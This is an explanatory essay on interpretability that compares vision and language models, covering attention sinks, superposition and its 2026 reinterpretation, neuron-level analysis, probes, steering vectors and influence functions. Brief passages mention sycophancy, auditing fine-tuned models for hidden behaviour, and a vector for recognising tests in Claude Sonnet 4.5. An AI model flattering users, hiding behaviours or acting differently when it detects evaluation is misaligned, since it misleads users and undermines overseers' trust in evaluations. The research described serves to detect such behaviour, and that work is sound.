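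Some of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relations between items converge while exact distances do not. Part of its evidence comes from comparing the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the links two models share in such networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to counting neighbours. They also showed that correcting for chance can remove a trend when researchers apply the correction to the best match across layers. They consider it an open question whether the models converge on overall distances.

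The retests focused on vision transformers, so the closest thing to a test of InceptionV1 is Li and colleagues' test of ResNets, which covered only categories.

### What a high score says about mechanism

Rotating all of a network's vectors together leaves every distance the same, so comparing neighbours before and after the rotation gives a perfect score. But the rotation may spread the signal from a neuron that fired only for dogs over a hundred neurons. High scores therefore can't show that two networks have matching neurons. At best they suggest that a direction in one network has a counterpart in the other.

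These results are even weaker evidence of shared circuits. A vision model may place dogs near wolves because both have fur and pointed ears, while a language model may do so because both words appear near "howl" and "pack". The neighbours match although the networks computed them from different evidence. LaFollette and Shanks's warning about inferring a shared mechanism from a shared function applies here too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish that two models represent the same thing.

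Tests of whether one network can use the other's vectors provide somewhat stronger evidence. Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, froze a vision model and a language model and trained only a linear map from text descriptions into the vision model's space. They used it to classify pictures from classes not used to train the map. The best language model averaged 45% accuracy across four data sets, and accuracy rose with the models' scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test (a correlation of 0.77). The language models must therefore encode some relationships between the new classes and the training classes that also hold for pictures, but this test doesn't show how they compute them.

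### Where the similarity stops

Brain recordings give a rough idea of which visual features have a counterpart in text. In *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025), Conwell, McMahon and colleagues used vision and language models to predict the activity of visual areas in four people and six macaques as they looked at 1,000 photographs. The vision models processed the photographs themselves, while the language models processed only captions. The scores below measure how well each kind of model predicted the responses.

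| Brain area | Vision models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Human, early | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, high-level | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| Macaque, early (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 |

In people, the language models matched brain activity almost as well as the vision models did in high-level visual areas, which respond to things like objects and bodies. They did far worse in early visual areas, which respond to things like edges. Macaques show a similar pattern although they have no language, so Conwell and colleagues attribute the match to structure in the visual world that people's descriptions preserve.

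The captions explain part of the drop. They don't list the angle of every edge, so a language model could not have predicted those responses, however it worked inside. For the same reason, training on text alone does little to teach a model such features. This is a drawback for InceptionV1 as a model organism, because these features are in its early layers, which are the ones researchers understand best.

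### Attention sinks and registers

Some similarities between vision and language models probably don't reflect anything in the world. In many language models, attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, even when it carries hardly any meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

The likely cause is the softmax function, which turns a head's raw scores s into attention weights:

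Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where a head should act only when a trigger appears, a softmax model must form an attention sink to do well. Small models whose weights didn't have to add up to one learned the same task and formed no sinks.

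Experiments on full language models support this. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that giving attention heads a gate that can shut off their output removed sinks from models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that the gate has to depend on what the model is currently processing, since a fixed gate left the sinks in place.

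Vision transformers do something similar. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reports that about 2% of the tokens in a large vision transformer had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens mostly came from patches of plain background. They held much less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did, and more about the whole image. A simple classifier that read one such token identified the type of aircraft in an image 79% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network reuses uninformative patches as scratch space. When they added a few blank tokens, called registers, the image tokens no longer had unusually long vectors.

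*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) links these tokens to the sinks in language models. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, points out that registers move the sink to a harmless place rather than removing it.

The match isn't exact. The vision tokens store information about the picture, whereas one explanation of the sinks in language models is that they let an attention head do almost nothing. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the experiments on more models. They found the long vectors in some small transformers, and in one of the larger ones they found a patch that attracted a lot of attention without a long vector. *Gated Attention* reports a similar separation in language models, where one kind of gate removed the extreme activations but left the sinks.

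InceptionV1 can't have attention sinks in this sense, because it has no attention weights that must add up to one. Convolutional classifiers might still store information about the whole image in uninformative background regions, but there is some reason to doubt it. A convolution moves information only between nearby positions and treats every position alike, and a ResNet already combines information from the whole image when it averages all positions at the end. Darcet and colleagues studied only transformers, and Baxevanakis and colleagues added two more transformer designs but no convolutional network. It would be easy to check whether a ResNet uses background regions this way by looking for positions with unusually large activations in its last feature maps and testing what a classifier can predict from them.

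Some oddities of transformers depend on the training data. Luo and Shen (2026), in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, found that GPT-2 trained on text has many more unusually large weights than the same architecture trained on images. Researchers need comparisons like this, which change only the data or only the architecture, to tell which of the two causes an oddity.

### Text features in models that see

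Sparse autoencoders allow a more specific test than counting neighbours, because they isolate individual features. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues took an autoencoder trained on the text-only model Gemma and applied it to a version of the multimodal model LLaVA that was built on Gemma. They gave the model pictures from 100 classes and looked at which text features became active.

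For pictures of dolphins, the most common feature at the first layer concerned cooking recipes and server deployment, which is presumably noise. By layer 10, a feature for underwater animals was active for 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. A classifier that used the features was nearly as accurate as the model's image encoder. At layer 12, pictures of clouds activated a feature for celestial glory and another for cloud computing. Clouds don't look like data centres, so the pictures seem to have activated the computing feature through the word "cloud".

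LLaVA's training should produce this result. The model's image encoder comes from CLIP, which learned from captions, and its developers then trained the language model on pictures paired with text. This gave the language model ample opportunity to learn to represent pictures of dolphins with the features it already used for the word. The result shows that text features can survive this training and come to respond to pictures, but it doesn't show that a separately trained vision network would have developed the same features.

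Other tests have the same limitation. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that pictures and text about the same class shared many of their most active features for most of the classes it examined, but it also tested this in LLaVA. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports promising but preliminary results with text-trained features in another multimodal model, PaliGemma 2. *Line of Sight* (2025) stresses that the features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its training data, and used paired pictures and text to get features that cover both.

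Training on text can also help a network learn to classify images, but this is weaker evidence of shared features than it may seem. Luo and Shen trained GPT-2 to classify small pictures into 100 classes. It reached 60.4% accuracy when it started from text-trained weights and 58.0% when it started from random ones. They also trained it on pictures from ten classes with completely random labels. The text-trained version memorised 94% of the labels, compared with 34% for the randomly initialised version. Random labels are unrelated to what the pictures show, so the advantage in that experiment must have come from weights that are easier to train.

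### What to expect at each level

A text-only model is unlikely to have counterparts of low-level visual features, such as edges and textures. A researcher might well find curve detectors in the part of a multimodal model that processes images, but would learn little from them about how the model handles text.

Vision and language networks are more likely to share features for concrete categories. A late feature in InceptionV1 that responds to dogs probably has a counterpart in a language model, probably with similar neighbours. A counterpart is less likely for things that are hard to photograph, such as planning or deception. Herbst and colleagues found that language models' alignment with vision rose with their scores on tests of knowledge, but not significantly with those on mathematical word problems.

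Attention sinks, like the effects of skip connections, depend on a particular component, so researchers who want to study attention sinks on images should use a vision transformer instead of InceptionV1.

A better test of shared concepts would combine two of these methods. Researchers could use half of a set of concepts to fit a rotation from InceptionV1's late layers to a text-only model, then apply it to pictures of the other half and see which text features activate. If pictures of dolphins still activated the feature for underwater animals, joint training couldn't be the reason. The test should also use individual pictures instead of averages, because vision and language models have agreed least on individual pictures.

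## Superposition: a hypothesis that began in a vision network

Superposition is probably the best test of whether a claim about general structure can transfer from vision networks to language models. The hypothesis began with one neuron and one circuit in InceptionV1. Researchers then developed a theory of it, and by 2024 much of the research on language model internals relied on it. In October 2026, one of the people who found the original evidence announced that they had misread it.

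### The original evidence

Neuron 4e:55 fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. On its own, it proves little, because the network might have learned cats and cars badly, or researchers might have missed something that the neuron's triggers have in common.

Stronger evidence came from the circuit, in which a clean car signal spreads over dog neurons in the next layer. The network already had a car feature, so a failure to learn one couldn't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was saving space.

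Polysemantic neurons don't by themselves imply superposition, which requires a layer to have more features than dimensions, so that some feature directions overlap. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways to have polysemantic neurons without superposition. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and the features lie along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each neuron's activation depends on both features, so both neurons look polysemantic. But the two directions are perpendicular, and the layer stores no more features than it has neurons. The other two ways are to represent features non-linearly and to compose representations without separate features.

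### How many features fit

To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the layer's activations by the feature's direction and adds up the products. If the directions uᵢ have length one and the features have strengths xᵢ, the reading for feature i is

xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ(uᵢ · uⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular to each other, but an m-dimensional space can contain at most m such directions.

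Accepting a little interference makes much more room. Choose directions at random by setting each coordinate to +1/√m or −1/√m. The chance that two of them overlap by more than ε is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps this much is below N²exp(−mε²/2). That is no more than one, which means that some suitable set of N directions must exist, as long as

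N ≤ exp(mε²/4)

In 10,000 dimensions, about the width of a large language model's residual stream, the formula allows 72 billion directions with overlaps of up to 0.1. Any two of these directions are within 6 degrees of perpendicular.

One of InceptionV1's early layers has 480 neurons. At the same tolerance, the formula guarantees only three directions there, far fewer than the 480 perpendicular ones already available. It becomes useful at overlaps of about 0.3, where it guarantees 49,000. Better arrangements than random ones may exist, but narrow layers gain less from using nearly perpendicular directions than wide ones do. The geometric argument for superposition is therefore stronger for a large language model than for InceptionV1, where researchers first proposed the hypothesis.

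Interference also adds up. If k other features are active at full strength in random directions, the total interference is typically √(k/m), where m is the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active features produce interference of about 0.1, and 10,000 produce interference of about 1, which is as large as the signal. So superposition is only useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

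### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition*, which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published in 2022, tested whether training finds such arrangements. A small network had to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

The network had two dimensions for five features, some of which counted more towards the error than others. How many it stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was zero. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

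Simple arithmetic shows why the pentagon works. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while corners further apart overlap by −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, its own reading is 1, its neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Setting b to −0.31 and replacing negative values with zero removes all the false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, each nearly cancels the other, so both end up reading zero, and the absent feature between them reads 0.31. The arrangement therefore works well only if such pairs are rarely active together.

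The researchers also trained small networks to compute with features in superposition, and suggested that real networks are "noisily simulating" larger and much sparser ones. This showed that superposition can happen, but it is harder to say whether it happens in a real network. The toy task rewarded the network for preserving every feature, while InceptionV1 only has to get the label right and can discard features it doesn't need for that. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* notes that the toy experiments also assumed unlimited data, and so left out memorisation.

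*computation in superposition two handcrafted models* notes that examples of networks that compute in superposition are still scarce, although its authors believe in the hypothesis. To study the mechanism, they first hand-built a network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

Language models seemed to need the theory even more than InceptionV1 did. In one small language model, for example, a single neuron fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. From 2023, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to undo the presumed superposition. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations a and computes

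f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ)

â = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λΣfᵢ, where λ sets how strongly training penalises feature activity. By May 2024 Anthropic had trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many features each responded to the same subject in several languages and in pictures.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied the method to the early layers of the network where the hypothesis began. It found extra curve detectors that fill gaps between the orientations of the known ones. If superposition is real, we would expect both these extra detectors and the splitting of some polysemantic neurons.

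The sparsity penalty could also explain this result, because it pushes an autoencoder to represent its input with rarely active features, however the network uses them. Curves vary continuously in angle, and a curve halfway between two detectors activates both a little. A dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons can give that combination a separate entry. The missing detectors may be features the network stored in superposition, or they may be a finer division of the range of angles its neurons already covered. The split neurons are harder to explain this way if their parts are unrelated.

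### A V shape and a frontal view

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer accepts the evidence he helped to find. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the two famous examples were errors. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

The Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) describes how Cammarata re-examined them. Feature visualization searches for the image that excites a neuron most, and because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs, the search tends to pick up whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team restricted the search to follow how real images activate the neuron. They also looked at what suppresses a neuron most, which the earlier work had mostly ignored.

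Seen this way, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It fires for cats, cars, a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had looked for a shape common to cats and cars and found none, so their conclusion depended partly on a failed search with weaker tools.

However, "V shape" is a loose description, and people looking for one can find it in many photographs. The evidence for the curve detectors was stronger because researchers drew curves, predicted the neurons' responses and rebuilt the neurons by hand. The new account would be as convincing if drawn Vs reliably activated the neuron and round-faced cats did not.

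The dog neurons responded to symmetrical objects that face the camera, as dogs in photographs often do. According to 高, the team traced the car signal through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. The signal is marked as "facing forward", then continues into separate circuits for cars and dogs.

More damagingly, Cammarata adds that if the network had stored the car feature across the dog neurons, something in a later layer would have to recover it from that combination, and he found nothing that does. This circuit is also the only one of its kind that he ever saw or that he and Olah published, and as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

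### Architecture and the last layer

InceptionV1's late layers seemed to be full of arbitrary mixtures of features, and researchers could interpret almost nothing in the last layer. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers "overflow", and says weak tools made interpretation even harder.

Cammarata tested this by training improved versions of the same size on the same data. Since 2014, engineers have changed image classifiers to help their deep layers learn. The best-known change is the skip connection, which InceptionV1 lacks. In versions with such ordinary improvements, he found 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

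This is good evidence that the confusion in the late layers came from InceptionV1's design rather than from a shortage of neurons, since the number of parameters didn't change. But the percentage may not generalize to networks that don't end in a list of labels. A classifier's last layer feeds directly into a thousand named classes, so we might expect its neurons to be easy to name. The improvement is still real, because InceptionV1 had the same advantage and did badly.

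Cammarata also trained the improved classifier at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Superposition predicts that a network that is too small will represent unrelated things with the same neurons. His smaller networks learned coarser concepts instead. They had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

In an experiment that 高 describes, Cammarata cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no skip connection, so signals could not go around it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One handled curves and rings, a job previously divided among ten detectors for different orientations, and two others covered circles.

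Layer 3b may be an easy place to run this test. It represents curves, circles and textures, which are related and often appear in the same photograph, so merging them makes sense under either theory. Superposition is supposed to combine unrelated things that rarely occur together, such as cars and dogs, which are represented in later layers. Squeezing one of those layers to ten neurons would be a harder test. The networks of different sizes partly address this, because cars are a late-layer concept.

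### Recursive generalization

Even the improved networks contain some neurons with puzzling combinations of triggers. Cammarata attributes most of these to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new triggers during training from the ones it already has. In a language model, he watched a neuron that detected the letters "iy" begin to also detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

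高 gives a visual example from the essay. A neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers. Its responses then spread to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense given the one before it.

If superposition is right and a network packs features together only because they don't interfere, many other packings would have worked almost as well, so knowing one of a neuron's triggers tells a researcher almost nothing about the rest. If neurons instead expand gradually from one feature to similar ones, a researcher can start from one trigger and look for others that resemble it. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produced messy late layers, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They had also expanded to similar features.

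A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so an explanation of this kind can be too easy to construct. Watching training makes it testable. The triggers should appear in order, with "diy" before "do it yourself", and an unrelated trigger that appeared without any intermediate step would count against the theory. It would also help to know how often a chain of similar length can connect the triggers of two random neurons.

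### Counting jobs in Qwen

Cammarata recalls in the essay that a 2023 study of a one-layer language model scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. By contrast, in his preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

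The word "pole" needs explaining, because neurons in recent language models work differently from those in InceptionV1. For an input x, the activation is typically

a = SiLU(w_g · x) × (w_u · x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The first factor acts as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so a can be too, and the neuron adds a times a fixed vector to the residual stream. It can therefore push the stream in either of two opposite directions. Cammarata counts these separately, so a neuron with one job when positive and a different one when negative passes on both counts. If the two poles were independent, both would have a single main job in about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still have two jobs. InceptionV1's neurons never output a negative number, so the 90% isn't directly comparable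 with the old counts for image classifiers.

Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on thresholds. Including weak activations adds related triggers. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Tools can also make related triggers seem unrelated. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated triggers until Cammarata noticed that the next word in many of those cases was "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier text.

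### Three tests on language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had challenged the case against neurons nine months before the essay, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They built circuits for particular tasks and asked how many parts a circuit needs to reproduce the model's behaviour. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects the answer, instead of removing neurons one at a time. About a hundred neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject), and circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no sparser.

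One reason for the change was that Arora and colleagues measured the activations of MLP neurons instead of the MLP layer's output. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to get the output that it adds to the residual stream, so the individual numbers in that output aren't neurons. The team's result removes an important argument for sparse autoencoders, but the neurons in a small circuit can all be hard to describe.

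*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper on descriptions, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss (its error at predicting text) by only 2.9%.

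They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these pathways into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method judges a neuron by whether the network uses its triggers in the same way, rather than by whether the triggers look alike.

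AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The comparison was with random text, which makes this fairly easy, because random text will seldom mention Colorado.

- In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

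- The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that fired the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The work supports a conclusion narrower than the essay's title. It applies best to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked what each neuron contributes to a model's output rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron looks like a classic case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

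In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually meant changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

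They read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so the accuracy of the 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the standard lens includes some very noisy positions in its average, and that discarding them improves the lens. The lens also expresses everything as single tokens, so a neuron whose second contribution doesn't correspond to a token might look cleaner than it is.

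If neurons are good units, they should also be useful. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out neurons without any extra training and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

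Some researchers kept studying individual neurons during the years of sparse autoencoders. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists earlier findings, such as families of neurons that recur in separately trained GPT-2 models and small groups of neurons that do arithmetic by rules of thumb. Interest in neurons has grown since the essay. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability data, announced in *The Residual Stream* (2026) that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

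### Cleaner neurons, but more of them

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the share of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within that limit.

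Larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose about twentyfold, and it rose in every other family of dense models (those without separate experts) as well:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
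| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Even the smallest Gemma needs more neurons for a single token than InceptionV1 has in total.

The study also casts doubt on the 92.2% figure. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. If that expert is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model, and there are reasons to think that model may behave differently.

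The post's title overstates its results. Needing more neurons doesn't mean that each one is muddled, and Cammarata would expect a larger model to divide its concepts among more neurons. inneratom-ai plan to test his 90% figure but haven't yet. They have shown that readable neurons aren't enough to make a network readable, because nobody can follow 286,000 neurons by eye for each token, even if every neuron has a perfect label.

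Several critics have made related complaints. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how a model reaches an answer. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely.

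The choice of text may matter too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to warn about behaviour nobody has seen before, so descriptions that work on ordinary documents may not help much. The post suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts, tokens known to make models malfunction, and patterns that a model can learn only from its prompt. Testing descriptions only on ordinary documents could miss other behaviour, just as testing the cat-and-car neuron only on photographs of animals would miss its response to cars. The 95% and 73% figures don't rule this out.

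### Did InceptionV1 mislead the field?

If Cammarata is right, researchers mistook a fault in one network's design for a general principle. They could have checked this long before 2026, because newer classifiers with skip connections were available when the Circuits project began. The project did compare InceptionV1 with one of them, but only on curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, which are found in the early layers. The evidence for superposition came from later layers, where InceptionV1 seems to have been least typical. A second example of the car circuit, in any network, would have been very informative.

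The work on InceptionV1 is only partly to blame for what happened next. Elhage and colleagues had trouble with MLP neurons in transformers in 2021, and the neuron that fires for both citations and Korean text is in a language model. Researchers would probably have looked for something like sparse autoencoders even if they had never seen the cat-and-car neuron. But the vision work gave them a ready explanation for their difficulties, which may have made them slower to suspect their tools.

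Vision networks also helped correct the mistake, if it was one. Cammarata could retrain an image classifier at many sizes, watch its neurons change during training, and cut a layer to ten neurons, all of which would be far more expensive with a frontier language model. One of the improved classifiers is the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands. But the case for clean neurons in language models depends on the experiments of Arora, Tigges, Shone and their colleagues, and it would still hold if the V-shape account turned out to be wrong.

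Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Both sides may be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. She argues that having it everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts, which yielded fewer parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

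The need for compression is certainly greater in the residual stream. A 96-layer model with the usual proportions has 384 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream. Those vectors can't all be perpendicular. If Linsefors is right, the hypothesis is correct about the residual stream, which InceptionV1 doesn't have, and neither the cat-and-car neuron nor its reinterpretation is evidence about superposition there.

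## Which interpretability methods carried over from vision to language

A method can carry over even if the theory behind it does not. Sparse autoencoders might remain useful even if superposition matters less than people thought, and a tool that assumes very little about features could work on two networks that share none. Researchers have tried most of the following methods on both images and text, sometimes moving them from language to vision, though people usually assume the reverse.

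### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe reads the activations of one layer and leaves the network itself unchanged. If h is the layer's list of activations, the probe computes

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

and training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed all over a network. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of test pictures. The error was 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, and between them it rose only once, by a single point.

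Later layers can make information about the picture easier to use, but they can't contain more of it than earlier layers, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly enough to escape only from the photograph.

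A good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information it finds. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV that goes some way towards fixing this. To study the concept "striped", they collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector. They then measure how a small step along v would change the network's score for a class k, such as zebra:

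S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations for picture x, and h_k turns those activations into the class score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any set of pictures produces a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5.

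They tested InceptionV1, among other networks. The results mostly matched common sense: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The vectors could also expose odd associations. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were all pinstripes.

Both ideas work on language models. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which a probe after each layer predicts a simple property, such as the number of lines in a piece of code. Researchers have also used probes to study hallucinations and to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

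Steering vectors are closely related to concept vectors. TCAV calculates the effect of an infinitesimal step along v, whereas steering takes a large step by replacing f(x) with f(x) + αv, then runs the rest of the model. For a language model, v is often the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts. Researchers used this simple method to find the vector for recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the more useful results in interpretability so far.

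These methods carried over easily because they need only a list of activations, some labelled examples, and a concept that corresponds at least roughly to a direction. The same procedure works for photographs and sentences. But vision research doesn't deserve all the credit, since Sharkey and colleagues trace probes to language processing, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on directions in word vectors.

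### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training examples that contributed to it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them from statistics into deep learning. They estimate how much a network's error on a particular test example would have changed if one training example had counted slightly more, without retraining the network for every training example, which would take far too much computation.

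The shortcut starts from weights θ that minimise the average loss over the training set. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. At the new minimum the gradient must again be zero, and differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives

H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The effect on a test example is therefore

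influence = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum. Neural networks usually have many weight settings that fit the training data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before it converges to any of them. Researchers also have to approximate the inverse of the Hessian because the matrix is so large. ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries.

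Koh and Liang succeeded with influence functions on a convolutional network of only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger networks as well in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed training examples one at a time, trained each network a little further from its existing weights, and compared the actual changes in test loss with the estimates. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network, 0.51 for a network with 44,000 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

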